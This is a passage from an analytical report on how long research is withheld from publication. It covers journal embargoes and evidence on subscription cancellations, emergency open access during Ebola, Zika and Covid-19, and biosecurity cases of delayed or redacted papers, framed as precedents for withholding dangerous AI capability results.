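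The prediction could already be checked against physics, the one field where free copies were plentiful. Physicists had for years posted their manuscripts on arXiv, a free online archive that held all the content of some journals, yet the American Physical Society and the Institute of Physics had seen no sign of increased cancellations. Beckett and Inger suggest this may be because some of the manuscripts had not passed peer review, which their respondents valued highly, or because few librarians knew about such archives. Under either explanation cancellations could still rise later, but the model had not predicted what had happened in physics so far.

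Prosser, who directed an alliance of European research libraries, used HighWire's journals as a second check. These journals made the final version of every article free after 6, 12 or 24 months. According to the model, they should have lost nearly half their market even with a 24-month embargo, yet they did not abandon the policy in large numbers. This is strong evidence against losses of that size. Prosser had no subscription figures, so smaller losses remain possible. The journals had also chosen the policy voluntarily, and most were in biology and medicine, where readers may be less willing to wait.

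In *Self-Archiving and Journal Subscriptions*, Harnad (2006), a prominent advocate of repositories, dismissed the preference study as invalid and said there was no evidence that deposit caused cancellations. Velterop (2006), under the same title, answered that market research always measures intentions and that waiting for actual cancellations would be "destructive testing". Velterop's point is a good reason to ask librarians about their plans, but it does not make their answers more accurate.

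Six years later, two British publishers' associations, ALPSP and The Publishers Association, asked libraries a simpler question, whether they would continue to subscribe if most of the content of research journals were free within six months of publication. According to their report, *The potential effect of making journals free after a six month embargo*, the question was emailed to about 950 libraries, of which roughly 800 received it and 210 replied.

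| Type of journal | Keep all subscriptions | Cancel some | Cancel all |
|---|---|---|---|
| Science, technology and medicine | 56% | 34% | 10% |
| Arts, humanities and social sciences | 35% | 42% | 23% |

The associations concluded that the effect on publishers' revenues would be considerable. Graham Taylor of The Publishers Association went further and said the findings showed that a six-month embargo was too short (Price, 2012, *New Report*). His association wanted funders to pay for gold open access instead.

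These percentages are shares of libraries, not of subscriptions or income. A library that would "cancel some" might drop one journal or several hundred. The survey also lacked a baseline for the cancellations that libraries were planning anyway, which the associations would have had to subtract to isolate the effect of the embargo. Cameron Neylon of the open access publisher PLOS told the Commons committee that a university librarian would say yes if asked simply whether the library would cancel some subscriptions this year.

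Neylon pointed out that only 3% of the British institutions said they would definitely cancel their science journals, compared with 10% worldwide. With 210 replies, chance could move the main figures by six or seven percentage points. Nearly three-quarters of the librarians who received the question did not answer it, and those who did may have been more worried about their budgets, or more loyal to journals, than the rest.

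The survey's main weakness as a guide to embargo length is that it asked only about six months. The libraries that said they would cancel might have done the same at 12 months. If the survey had also asked about 12 months, and far fewer libraries had said they would cancel, the associations would have had an argument for 12 months over six. Chris Wickham of the British Academy, who found the survey more convincing than any other research on the subject, told the committee that somebody still needed to study embargoes of 12, 24 and 36 months in each discipline.

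Other surveys by ALPSP, one of the two associations, gave conflicting results. Wise cited one from 2006 in which embargo length was the most important factor in decisions to cancel. Neylon cited another, from a few years before 2012, in which it was among the least important. Librarians may have changed their minds, or the wording may have influenced their answers. Either way, these answers are a poor basis for choosing between a six-month and a 12-month embargo.

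### What download counts can show

Download counts at least measure what readers do. *What is the Lifespan of a Research Article?* (Davis, 2013), a study for the Association of American Publishers, examined 2,812 journals from 13 publishers. It calculated each journal's usage half-life, the median age of the articles downloaded from the publisher's website. A half-life of three years means that half the downloads are of articles more than three years old.

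Only 3% of the journals had a half-life under 12 months, and nearly 17% had a half-life over six years. The median half-life was 25 to 36 months in the health sciences and 49 to 60 months in the humanities, physics and mathematics. Many of the larger publishers supplied a single month of downloads from 2013, while some smaller ones supplied three months or a year. Davis says this method underestimates the true half-life, but he considers the main results robust.

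Some publishers argued that these figures justified longer embargoes, because articles in a journal with a long half-life are read mostly after their first year. The 2013 Scholarly Kitchen essay argues more carefully that the NIH's experience with a 12-month embargo may be a poor guide to history or mathematics, because health sciences articles have by far the shortest half-lives. This is a good reason not to apply one field's embargo length to another, but it doesn't establish the right length for either field.

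A publisher would need a rule to convert a half-life into an embargo length. A reader of The Scholarly Kitchen remarked that some people might multiply the half-life by 0.5 and others by 1.5, while he would multiply it by zero. For a journal with a half-life of four years, these rules give embargoes of two years, six years and none. A publisher cannot use download counts to choose among them, because the choice depends on what the embargo is supposed to achieve.

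In SPARC's *Open Library Letter on “Journal Usage Half-Life” and Embargo Periods*, more than 40 library leaders say that libraries do not use half-lives when deciding which journals to cancel, and often buy journals in large bundles anyway. Wise objected that libraries certainly do look at usage, and that an international standard exists for reporting it to them. Both statements can be true, because a half-life measures the age of the articles downloaded rather than the number of downloads. Suppose one journal has 10,000 downloads a year and a half-life of one year, while another at the same price has 100 downloads and a half-life of six years. A library short of money will cancel the second. A longer embargo would do little to save it, since few people read its articles at any age.

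Physics again fits the theory poorly. Its half-lives are among the longest, so an embargo based on them would also be among the longest. Yet physicists' manuscripts are often free before the journal publishes the article, and Neylon told the committee there was no evidence that the subscription system in physics had collapsed.

Another study by Davis bears more directly on whether free copies reduce journals' income. Medical Xpress' *New evidence shows PubMed Central undermines journal usage* (2013) reports his finding that articles lose readers on the journals' own websites when copies are available in PubMed Central, the NIH's archive. Wise considered this important because librarians consult usage figures when they choose subscriptions. Losing readers may also directly reduce a journal's advertising income.

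Even so, a fall in downloads need not lead to a fall in subscriptions. The Institute of Physics reported that its journals with good arXiv coverage had low use on its own site, while those with poor coverage had medium to high use. Yet it was one of the two publishers that had seen no increase in cancellations. Free copies had apparently drawn readers away, but libraries had continued to pay. They may have wanted the final versions, or they may have bought the journals in a package they could not easily break up.

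### Trials and journals that gave up their embargoes

An experiment could avoid many of these difficulties by assigning different embargoes to similar journals and counting subscription renewals. The closest to such an experiment was PEER, a European project in which 12 publishers placed manuscripts from about 250 journals in repositories. The project's chair reported in a comment on The Scholarly Kitchen that this had no effect on the journals' paid usage. Neylon said that traffic to publishers' sites had risen slightly.

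The publishers, however, had chosen the embargoes themselves. Most were 12 months and some were 6 or 18, though Audrey McCulloch, the chief executive of ALPSP, put the upper limit at 24. The chair explained that the organisers had wanted to test how sensitive journals were to different lengths, but owners would not risk their journals by offering very short embargoes. A publisher would naturally give a six-month embargo to a journal it thought could withstand one. PEER therefore showed that embargoes publishers considered safe did no visible harm during the project, but not what would have happened to the same journals under shorter ones. It also measured usage, not subscriptions.

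Davis was also reluctant to generalise from a repository that the organisers had built for the trial. PubMed Central was older and presented manuscripts much as a journal would, with images in the text and a printable version. Readers might find its copies a better substitute for the journal than a double-spaced manuscript with all the figures at the end.

PEER did show clearly that few authors deposit a manuscript when invited to. The chair said that publishers had invited deposits for 11,000 papers and that authors had made only 70. McCulloch gave the figures as nearly 12,000 invitations and 120 deposits. On either count, about 1% or less of the invitations led to a deposit. Beckett and Inger had assumed that free copies would exist for at least 40% of a journal's articles, so allowing authors to deposit threatens subscriptions much less than requiring them to.

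SAGE, Emerald and the Royal Society have abandoned embargoes, and by 2019 nobody had documented a financial loss at any of them. SAGE lets authors share their accepted manuscripts immediately. Tom Merriweather, a SAGE executive, said in 2019 that he had found no evidence that this hurt subscriptions, according to Times Higher Education. His colleague David Ross accepted that some libraries might in theory cancel, but said that SAGE had not experienced it. Emerald dropped the embargo on all its journals in 2017 and reported a positive response from authors.

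These companies had money at stake and could see their own accounts, so their statements deserve some weight. But none of them published subscription figures from before and after the change, or compared its journals with similar ones under embargo. SAGE may not have changed its policy at all. *Times Higher Education* says that the company had never enforced embargoes, whereas Campbell and colleagues date its policy of immediate sharing to 2013. Publishers that expect heavy losses are unlikely to drop their embargoes voluntarily. And if few authors used the permission to share immediately, the journals never faced the competition from free copies that other publishers fear.

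The publishers' best evidence of actual cancellations comes from individual journals. Wise described several on a mailing list about open access, in an exchange with David Prosser (2015). The *Journal of Clinical Investigation* made its articles free without any embargo in 1996, lost about 40% of its institutional subscriptions over time, and returned to charging readers in 2009. Wise also mentioned *Annals of Mathematics*, *Genetics* and two other journals. She said that some of her examples had lost their subscribers over five or ten years, and that publishers had understood the effect only in hindsight.

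The 40% loss is large, and it comes from counting subscriptions rather than asking for opinions. But libraries cancelled journals for many other reasons between 1996 and 2009, and without a comparison group there is no way to know how many subscriptions this journal would have lost anyway. Its readers could also get every article free on publication, which few journals face under green open access. The case suggests that making everything free immediately can reduce subscriptions, but it doesn't show whether a 12-month embargo protects a journal better than a six-month one.

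Other single cases point in different directions. *Molecular Biology of the Cell* opens its articles after only two months, while *Genetics* lengthened its embargo from six to 12 months. Davis warns against drawing a general conclusion from either. Elsevier itself had about ten journals with six-month embargoes in 2015. Wise believed these were sustainable because the journals covered very fast-moving fields, where subscribers presumably cannot wait six months for an article.

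Campbell and colleagues identified SAGE and Taylor & Francis as two cases that could have been more informative. Taylor & Francis began a trial of immediate deposit for its library and information science journals in 2011. If the two companies had shared their records, researchers could have looked for cancellations after the change. The working group, which included librarians and people from Elsevier's parent company and ALPSP, also proposed surveying everyone affected by embargoes, at a cost of about $50,000. That is very little for an industry in which Elsevier alone had revenues of about £2 billion in 2012.

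### No good evidence, or no effect?

The Commons committee reviewed the dispute in 2013. Wise told its members that Elsevier had not yet seen clear evidence of cancellations, though in some places free copies were eroding sales of single articles. In its report that September, the committee found "no available evidence base" to indicate that short or even zero embargoes cause libraries to cancel. It recommended that the research councils return to their original limits of 6 and 12 months. The government refused, saying publishers needed a transition period. Neither side had derived its numbers from data. Because the committee's finding also covered zero embargoes, it gave no more support to a six-month limit than to having no embargo.

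Suber, who directed Harvard University's Office for Scholarly Communication, notes that at congressional hearings in 2008, 2010 and 2012, publishers also could not cite any evidence of cancellations. Danny Kingsley, the head of scholarly communication at Cambridge University, wrote in 2015 that no evidence linked repository copies to cancelled subscriptions. Wise then cited the surveys, the half-lives and the individual journals, and said that Elsevier drew on about ten years of experience in setting embargoes. Prosser replied that if this experience had revealed a link between embargoes and cancellations, she should publish it.

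Kingsley's claim is too strong if evidence includes anything that makes a conclusion somewhat more likely. The *Journal of Clinical Investigation* did lose subscribers, and librarians did say they would cancel. But she is right that nobody had shown a causal link. She later served with Campbell and McCulloch on the working group, which agreed that the link between embargo length and cancellations was "not proven". The group also saw good reason to doubt that subscribers would keep paying if every article were free immediately.

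Publishers can argue for caution without showing past losses. The 2013 essay in The Scholarly Kitchen argues that nobody can find the point at which an embargo becomes too short without crossing it and doing damage. Wise told the committee that policymakers could always shorten embargoes later, but that lengthening them would not bring back a journal that had closed. It is therefore sensible to start with long embargoes and shorten them gradually, provided that somebody measures the effect each time. Publishers mostly did not shorten theirs in this way. Some journals, including *Genetics* and the *Journal of Clinical Investigation*, have reversed course and survived. A publisher can test a short embargo on a few titles and withdraw it, but not once a funder has made the limit compulsory.

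It is therefore largely true that people chose the lengths of journal embargoes without empirical support. The White House took some account of experience when it set a default of 12 months, as did *The Lancet* when it chose six, but neither used a stated rule to convert a measurement into a number of months. Choosing among embargoes of 6, 12 and 24 months would require a comparison of cancellations at similar journals under each length, and nobody has published one.

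There is fairly good evidence that a 12-month embargo does not cause large, rapid losses of subscriptions in biomedicine. By the end of 2013, the NIH policy had been in force for more than five years, and publishers campaigning against shorter limits had not produced examples of lost subscriptions, though they had good reason to. This does not show that embargo length has no effect, because smaller losses could have escaped notice. A library may negotiate a lower price for a package of journals instead of cancelling one of them, or decline to buy a new journal because its articles will soon be free. Confidentiality clauses in subscription contracts also prevent outsiders from seeing what libraries pay.

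The evidence is weaker for shorter embargoes. Some journals have survived for years with six-month embargoes, but they or their publishers chose those embargoes. SAGE and Emerald reported no harm from having no embargo, but probably only some of their articles had free copies. Now that large funders require immediate deposit, many journals will have no embargo and free copies of a large share of their articles, a combination that neither PEER nor the zero-embargo publishers tested.

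Suber also argues that even proven losses to publishers would justify longer embargoes only if public policy should protect publishers' income before giving the public access to research it has paid for. He rejects that assumption and would weigh any proven harm to publishers against the benefit to researchers and taxpayers. Even with an exact count of cancellations at every possible embargo length, somebody would still have to decide how many lost subscriptions a month of earlier access is worth.

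## Outbreaks: what happened when journals lifted restrictions for Ebola, Zika and Covid-19

A month of earlier access should matter most during an epidemic, when doctors and officials have to act on whatever research they can read. Since 2016, publishers have several times suspended their usual access embargoes for articles about a particular disease. Publishers and research funders also tried to shorten the months between finishing a study and publishing it in a journal, when even subscribers cannot read the results.

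### What the signatories promised

During the 2013 to 2016 Ebola epidemic in West Africa, scientists and officials shared some kinds of information much faster than others, as Modjarrad, Moorthy and colleagues (2016) describe in *Developing Global Norms for Sharing Data and Results during Public Health Emergencies*. Some laboratories published the virus's genetic sequence within days of receiving samples, and vaccine teams in Africa, Europe and North America exchanged results unusually quickly. But surveillance data came out comparatively slowly early in the epidemic.

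The World Health Organization (WHO) called a meeting in Geneva in September 2015 to find out why. One obstacle to sharing data was that researchers feared journals would reject a paper if its main findings were already public. Editors of leading medical journals said they would not reject papers for that reason. The editors could do less about the other obstacles. Some researchers lacked the technical means to share data, and some expected others to analyse and publish it without giving them credit.

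The meeting also discussed how long clinical trial results should stay private. Outside emergencies, people in the field often consider 12 months acceptable. Everyone at the meeting agreed that this was much too long for an emergency, but they did not agree on a shorter limit. They recommended that the people running each trial commit to a timetable before it began.

The promises that followed were written in a hurry. In February 2016 the WHO declared an emergency over birth defects associated with the Zika virus. Farrar, then the director of Wellcome, emailed funders and journals a draft statement and gave them until the next afternoon to sign. More than 30 organisations did. The draft cited the experience of Ebola and the Geneva agreement, but gave no estimate of the harm delay had caused.

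According to Wellcome's *Global scientific community commits to sharing data on Zika*, journals promised to make all their Zika content free to read. They also promised not to reject a paper because its authors had already posted the data or a preprint (a manuscript put online before peer review). Funders promised to require researchers to set up ways of sharing checked interim and final data "as rapidly and widely as possible", including with the WHO. The statement set no deadline in days and did not require anyone to post a preprint.

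The journals had promised free access only for Zika, so Wellcome asked again in June 2018, when Ebola broke out in the Democratic Republic of Congo. Wellcome's *Sharing research findings and data relevant to the Ebola outbreak* repeated the 2016 terms, this time before the WHO had declared an emergency.

The Covid-19 statement of January 2020, Wellcome's *Sharing research data and findings relevant to the novel coronavirus (COVID-19) outbreak*, went further. Its signatories, eventually 160 organisations, undertook to help ensure that findings appeared as preprints before journal publication. Journals would also send relevant papers to the WHO as soon as they were submitted. However, articles had to stay free "at least for the duration of the outbreak", a time limit that the Zika statement had not contained.

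### How many results appeared early

Johansson, Reich and colleagues (2018), in *Preprints*, searched five online archives for preprints on Ebola and Zika and matched them with later journal articles. Only 2.7% of the Ebola articles and 3.8% of the Zika articles had appeared first as preprints, a difference that chance could just about explain. The share was higher for publishers that signed the 2016 statement than for the rest, at 7.8% against 1.7%. But it had also been higher before they signed, so their existing policies are a likelier explanation than the statement.

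Preprints typically appeared about 150 days before the journal article. Perkins (2019), in *Letter to the editor*, examined 16 prominent papers on modelling epidemics. Five had been posted as preprints, 111 to 222 days before journal publication. An epidemic can end in that time. Peiperl (2018) notes in *Preprints in medical research* that the SARS epidemic of 2003 was over before 93% of the journal articles about it appeared.

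The 150 days may understate the usual wait, because the calculation leaves out preprints that were still under review when the study ended. It also measures only how slow journals are. Johansson and colleagues did not estimate how many infections earlier publication had prevented or could have prevented.

Scientists posted far more preprints during Covid-19. Fraser, Brierley and colleagues (2021), in *The evolving role of preprints in the dissemination of COVID-19 research*, counted more than 125,000 publications on the disease in the first ten months of 2020, about a quarter of them preprints. Yet Waltman, Pinfield and colleagues (2021), in *Scholarly Communication in Times of Crisis*, found an earlier preprint for only 5% of the peer-reviewed publications. Both findings can hold because many preprints had not become journal articles.

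| Outbreak | Period studied | Preprints | Journal articles | Articles with an earlier preprint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ebola | May 2014 to January 2016 | 75 | 1,641 | 2.7% |
| Zika | November 2015 to August 2017 | 174 | 2,187 | 3.8% |
| Covid-19 | January 2020 to April 2021 | about 40,000 | about 150,000 | 5% |

The first two rows come from Johansson and colleagues. The third comes from Waltman and colleagues, who used a different method, also counted conference papers and book chapters, and thought the true share was a little higher than 5%.

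Journals also published Covid-19 papers faster. Among preprints that reached a journal by the end of October 2020, Fraser and colleagues found that the median time from posting to publication was 68 days for those about Covid-19 and 116 days for others posted in the same months. Posting a Covid-19 preprint gave readers a head start of about ten weeks, much less than the five months for Ebola and Zika, though a ten-month study misses the slowest papers.

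Signatories largely kept their promise of free access. About 90% of peer-reviewed Covid-19 publications were free to read, according to Waltman and colleagues, several of whom worked for publishers that had signed. The promise to share data was poorly kept, except for genetic sequences. A publisher could make its own articles free with a single decision, but preprints and data sharing depended on the choices of thousands of researchers. RoRI's *Commitments to early sharing of research and data during the pandemic*, a summary by the research institute behind the study, reports that no group felt able to take full responsibility for the preprint promise, for example by making preprints compulsory. Yet a journal could require them, as *eLife* did from July 2021, when it began reviewing only papers already available as preprints.

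It is hard to tell how much difference the statements themselves made. In *From intent to impact*, Chiarelli, Loffreda and colleagues (2022) compared signatories with non-signatories, using research on other respiratory viruses to account for existing differences between them. They warn that this method cannot separate the effect of the 2020 statement from the effects of other steps the same organisations took because of the pandemic.

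None of these counts measures benefits to patients. *Data sharing for novel coronavirus (COVID-19)* (Moorthy, Henao Restrepo and colleagues, 2020) reports that the early release of the coronavirus's genome let laboratories develop accurate tests. This is the clearest case of a benefit, but scientists released the genome through a public database, so the case supports fast data sharing and has little to do with journal embargoes.

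Faster publication also helped flawed research spread. A preprint posted in January 2020 suggested a link between the new coronavirus and HIV. Its authors withdrew it within three days under heavy criticism, but people mentioned it on Twitter more than 16,000 times. Peer review might have stopped the paper, but it would have taken much longer than three days.

### When the exceptions ended

A promise to keep articles free for "the duration of the outbreak" depends on who decides that the outbreak is over. In August 2022, *Monkeypox and open access*, by cOAlition S, the group of funders behind Plan S, complained that some publishers had begun to restore paywalls while the Covid-19 pandemic continued. In 2023, after governments had ended their emergency declarations, the National Library of Medicine's *Update on Access to Coronavirus-Related Articles in PubMed Central* reported that some publishers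 had removed articles from its archive. Most of the more than 350,000 articles supplied by over 50 publishers stayed available.

Lemke, Dorsch and Peters (2023), in *Post-pandemic changes in the adoption of OA models*, checked the same 191,117 Covid-19 articles in April 2022 and April 2023. The share that publishers had made free without an open licence, and could therefore close again, fell by 6.46%, while a comparison group of cancer articles showed no similar fall. This supports the complaint that publishers were withdrawing access. But the share of Covid-19 articles with no known free version also fell, partly because more copies had appeared in repositories, so readers who knew where to look had probably not lost access overall.

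### The papers that warned of Ebola in Liberia

In April 2015, campaigners for free access seemed to have an example of a paywall that cost lives. Two Liberian health officials and an adviser from a medical charity wrote in the *New York Times* that they had stumbled on a forgotten 1982 paper. According to *1982 study suggested Ebola was in Liberia then*, a report by the infectious disease news service CIDRAP, German researchers had tested blood taken from 433 Liberians in 1978 and 1979 and found Ebola antibodies in 26 of them (6%). The researchers warned that Liberian medical staff might meet active cases and should prepare to prevent outbreaks in hospitals. Three studies published in 1986 found antibodies in 10.6% to 14% of those sampled. As far as the three writers knew, no senior official at the health ministry had heard of these findings.

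The writers thought the outcome might have been different if the findings had led to preparations. Others turned this into a claim about paywalls. SPARC's *Don't Think Open Access Is Important?* suggested that open access might have prevented much of the outbreak. A Cambridge University blog post, *32-year old Elsevier paper could have averted Ebola* (2015), noted that the publisher charged $31 for the three-and-a-half-page paper.

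This single case, reconstructed after the disaster, cannot prove that the paywall did any harm. The officials did not know the paper existed, so the price did not deter them. None of the studies had a Liberian co-author who might have told the ministry about them. According to an essay in The Scholarly Kitchen (2015), at least some of the papers should have been free to Liberian institutions through Research4Life, a scheme for poorer countries, though it was unclear whether the institutions had registered.

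Even officials who had read the paper might not have acted on it. Its authors had some doubt that their test detected only Ebola, and the country later went through civil war and had few working laboratories. It is also easy to overrate this paper in hindsight, because nobody has counted how many equally worrying papers from the 1980s described dangers that never materialised.

The case is even less useful for choosing an embargo's length. The paper was still behind a paywall after more than 30 years, whereas an embargo of 12 or even 24 months would have ended by 1984, three decades before the epidemic. If the paywall did do harm, any embargo that ended before the epidemic could have prevented it.

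### Does an exception concede the cost?

By August 2022 science leaders had asked publishers four times in under seven years to open research on a particular disease. The fourth request concerned monkeypox, and the White House's *The Scholarly Publishing Community and Research Organizations Respond* (2022) lists Elsevier, *The Lancet* and *Nature* among those that agreed. cOAlition S argued that urgency should not decide who can read research, and that funders should require immediate free access to all the work they pay for. By this reasoning, a publisher that opens its articles to help save lives during an epidemic accepts that closing them does harm. Research on cancer and malaria stays closed, though people with those diseases also need treatments.

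In *Knowledge sharing during public health emergencies*, written for Médecins Sans Frontières, Delaunay, Kahn and colleagues (2016) point out that a call to share knowledge after an outbreak has begun comes late, because countries at risk need arrangements for collecting and sharing data beforehand. The same objection applies to lifting restrictions on journal articles only after an outbreak has begun, since nobody knew in 2012 that research on Zika would soon be urgent.

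Publishers can answer that a temporary exception costs them little. Even in early 2021, only about 8% of new peer-reviewed publications in biomedicine and health concerned Covid-19. A library would be unlikely to cancel a medical journal because 8% of its articles were free, a far smaller share than the 40% in Beckett and Inger's study. Publishers could also restrict access to many of the articles again later. Opening everything permanently would put much more of their income at risk.

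This answer rebuts the charge of inconsistency. A publisher can believe that embargoes always do readers some harm, and that the harm outweighs the lost income only for a few articles in an emergency. But a publisher who believes this accepts that embargoes also do harm in ordinary times, and has to explain why 12 months of it is acceptable. The emergency exceptions don't help with that, because studies of compliance counted articles, not cancelled subscriptions or patients treated sooner, and so cannot show whether six months would be better than 12.

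### Emergencies and dangerous results

Outbreak research differs from a dangerous AI result in who benefits from reading it. Most of it helped doctors, vaccine developers and officials, and almost nobody could have used a map of Zika cases to do harm. The exceptions are studies of how to make pathogens more dangerous, some of which scientists and governments have tried to withhold. For most outbreak papers, the harm from publication (*h*) was close to zero, while the epidemic raised the harm from delay (*c*), so under the bicycle-lock model, journals should publish at once. The experience of Ebola, Zika and Covid-19 is consistent with that conclusion but cannot help to set a delay for a result with a large *h*.

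In an emergency, some people may need to learn of a dangerous result sooner than others. Suppose one gang has started opening bicycle locks with the chatbot's help. The lock-maker should hear about the method immediately, even if the team had planned to check its work for another month. Publishing the instructions that day could let hundreds of other gangs use them, so the team might withhold them from everyone else for longer than it had intended. If most thieves already know the trick, however, secrecy mainly harms cyclists who could have bought another lock. Project Zero leans towards publication in such cases, setting a much shorter deadline for flaws already under attack. The holder therefore needs to know how many attackers have the method before deciding whether an emergency is a reason to tell the public sooner or later.

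The Covid-19 statement included a promise to send papers to the WHO before publication. Hindawi, an open access publisher, emailed researchers with relevant papers and forwarded their work until the WHO, which was inundated, asked it to stop. Springer Nature gave its authors 24 hours to raise concerns before it sent their papers, and ended the arrangement in November 2020 by agreement with the WHO. An AI company that privately warned a government agency or a software vendor of every worrying result could overwhelm it in the same way. Defenders benefit from early notice only if they have enough staff to read the warnings and act on them, so the sender has to pick out the few that need a response.

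## Biology: case histories of delayed and redacted research

Biologists have delayed or redacted only a few dangerous results, but these are the closest precedents for withholding an AI capability result. In these cases, the harm from publication (*h* in the bicycle-lock model) could be very large, and developing a defence might take years.

| Case | Who wanted the delay | How long it lasted | What ended it | Did a measurement play a part? |
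|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paper on the milk supply, 2005 | A US health official | About four weeks | Talks between the publisher and the government | Not in the length |
| Bird flu papers, 2011–12 | A US advisory board | Roughly four to six months after the board's advice | The board reversed its advice | Laboratory data changed views of the danger |
| Pause in bird flu experiments, 2012–13 | The researchers | About a year instead of 60 days | The researchers declared that its aims were met or nearly met | No |
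| Botulinum type H sequence, 2013–14 | The discoverer | 14 months | Other scientists published it after early tests of an antitoxin | Yes |
| AI-designed proteins, 2023–25 | The researchers, after a White House adviser's warning | 23 months, with some details still restricted | DNA suppliers adopted a fix and a journal accepted restricted access | Yes |

### Editors agree on a rule without a time limit

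After the terrorist attacks of September 2001 and the anthrax letters that followed, some scientists and politicians worried that journals might be publishing instructions for biological weapons. In January 2003 a group of editors, scientists and officials, including the editors of *Nature*, *Science* and the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* (*PNAS*), met in Washington to agree on a response. Their *Statement on Scientific Publication and Security* (Journal Editors and Authors Group, 2003) accepted that some information is too dangerous to publish, but said that its signatories could not yet capture it with lists or definitions. It said that a paper should "be modified, or not be published" if an editor concluded that its potential harm outweighed its benefits, and did not mention publishing such a paper later.

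American government policy left little room for a delay either. A 1985 Reagan administration directive allows scientists to publish fundamental research freely unless the government classifies it. *A New Approach to Evaluating the Risk–Benefit Equation* describes this as a choice between open publication and classification, with nothing in between. Classification was impractical for work already done in ordinary laboratories, so editors have almost always published such papers in full.

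The journals rarely used their new powers. Rappert (2014), in *Why has Not There been More Research of Concern?*, collected figures from publishers and funders. In a sample of 16,000 manuscripts submitted to the American Society for Microbiology's journals after 2003, only three went to extra reviewers on security grounds. The publisher of *Nature* received 74,000 biology submissions between 2005 and 2008, identified 28 as having dual-use potential, and rejected none for that reason. *Dual Use Results and Scientific Journals*, a set of slides by *Nature*'s editor, Philip Campbell, gives some earlier counts. Senior editors at the microbiology society had checked more than 500 manuscripts about closely regulated pathogens and toxins and had withheld none. *PNAS* had received more than 100 papers involving the most dangerous class of agents, and had not refused, delayed or modified any before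 its paper on the milk supply.

These figures could mean that few papers are dangerous, or that reviewers overlook the danger. The US government was spending billions of dollars on biodefence at the time, which should have produced more sensitive research. Rappert attributes the low numbers partly to how reviewers identify and describe risks, and notes that outsiders learn little about how reviews turn out. Scientific bodies also complained that many researchers did not know others could misuse their work. Either way, journals gained almost no experience of choosing a delay.

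### Four weeks of talks about milk

Lawrence Wein and Yifan Liu of Stanford University wrote a paper on how terrorists might poison the US milk supply and how the industry could prevent it. In autumn 2004 Wein discussed the work with the health department, the White House, the Department of Homeland Security and the dairy industry. A health official asked for a copy. Wein sent it, heard nothing back, and assumed nobody objected.

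*PNAS* was about to publish the paper in late May 2005 when Stewart Simonson, an assistant secretary at the health department, asked the journal not to. He called the paper a "road map for terrorists", according to CBS News' *Poisoned Milk Report Concerns Feds*. The journal held the paper back while officials met representatives of the National Academy of Sciences, which owns *PNAS*. It published the paper on 28 June, after a delay of four weeks according to McCook's *PNAS publishes bioterror paper after all*.

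The delay lasted four weeks because the Academy took that long to hear the government's objections and decide that they were not strong enough. Nobody had chosen that length in advance. Bruce Alberts, the Academy's president, said that a terrorist could already find anything useful in the paper on the internet. He also learned during the talks that the industry had improved a safeguard since 2001, so the country might be safer than Wein and Liu had estimated. This was evidence about *h*, but it was relevant to whether to publish, not to how long to wait. No new defence became available during the four weeks, and the health department still objected at the end.

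Publication could also push others to act, much as a disclosure deadline does in software. Many food protection guidelines were voluntary, and Alberts hoped that alerting the public and state governments would improve compliance. Wein told Check (2005), in *Bioterror paper gets online*, that he had not seen government or industry begin to take deliberate attacks as seriously as accidental contamination. *PNAS* had put the paper through the special review that the editors agreed on in 2003, and published it without substantive changes. Elisa Harris, a security analyst at the University of Maryland, concluded from the dispute that journals needed real guidelines.

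### Bird flu and the missing list of readers

The National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB), a new government panel, was due to hold its first meeting two days after the milk paper appeared. Its hardest case came in 2011, after Ron Fouchier's group in the Netherlands and Yoshihiro Kawaoka's at the University of Wisconsin had each made a form of H5N1 bird flu that spread through the air between ferrets, which scientists use as stand-ins for people. The natural virus had killed more than half of the few people known to have caught it, but it did not spread readily from person to person.

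The groups had submitted their papers to *Science* and *Nature*. In December 2011 the board unanimously recommended that the journals publish the conclusions but leave out details that others would need to repeat the work. The board had no legal power over the journals, but both delayed publication, according to CIDRAP's *NSABB reverses recommendation on H5N1 studies* (2012). The board set no date for releasing the missing details, so it was proposing to redact them indefinitely, with access only for people who needed to know.

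In February 2012 the WHO convened a meeting in Geneva, where the researchers presented unpublished data. Twenty-two scientists and health officials from 11 countries then called for full publication. The researchers revised their papers, and the US government asked NSABB to review them again. NSABB's *Findings and Recommendations* (2012) records that on 30 March the board voted unanimously for publishing Kawaoka's paper in full, and by 12 to 6 for publishing the data, methods and conclusions of Fouchier's after some corrections. *Nature* published Kawaoka's paper online on 2 May, and *Science* published Fouchier's in June.

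After seeing the clarified data, the majority no longer thought that the papers would enable misuse in the near term. New information from the field suggested that the results could help officials watch for dangerous strains and prepare vaccines. Members also feared that other countries would resent the United States for withholding such results and would share fewer of their own. In the model's terms, the board's estimate of *h* had fallen and its estimate of the cost of delay (*c*) had risen, though it didn't put a number on either. The six dissenters saw the same data and concluded that Fouchier's paper would directly help an attacker.

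Ken Berns, a member of the board, also gave a practical reason, saying in *One Study, Two Paths* that the government "couldn't make redaction work". No good international mechanism existed for sending the details to those who needed them, and no agency was willing to take on the job. The board called for a secure way to share sensitive findings. Redaction therefore failed partly because nobody had prepared a list of approved readers or a way to reach them. A longer delay would have helped only if somebody had used the time to prepare both.

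Meanwhile, the researchers had also paused their experiments. This pause resembled postponing the training of an AI model, because it prevented new results instead of withholding finished ones. They planned to stop for 60 days to explain the work's benefits and safety precautions and to give governments time to review their rules. The pause lasted about a year and continued for months after both papers were public.

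Forty scientists ended the H5N1 research moratorium on 23 January 2013, declaring that its aims had been met in some countries and nearly met in others. The United States, which funded much of the work, had still not finished its guidelines. Richard Ebright, a molecular biologist at Rutgers University, called the decision "premature and irresponsible" in CIDRAP's *Research moratorium on modified H5N1 viruses ends* (2013), because nobody had independently assessed the risks and benefits. An editorial in *Nature* regretted the lack of a formal, quantitative assessment. The 60 days originally planned for the pause were shorter than governments needed, and the researchers who ended it were those who wanted to resume work.

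### Botulinum type H and the wait for an antitoxin

The clearest case of event-triggered release in biology began with a baby who had botulism, a paralysing illness caused by a bacterial toxin. Stephen Arnon's team at the California Department of Public Health found what seemed to be a new type of the toxin, the first in more than 40 years. In the team's tests, the available antitoxins did not neutralise it. The *Journal of Infectious Diseases* published two papers on the discovery in October 2013 but waived its usual requirement that authors release the genetic sequence. According to CIDRAP's *Scientists find new botulinum toxin, withhold genetic details*, the team wanted to keep anyone from making the toxin before an effective antitoxin existed. Helen Branswell reported in *Scientific American* that the journal planned to add the sequence once such an antitoxin had been developed.

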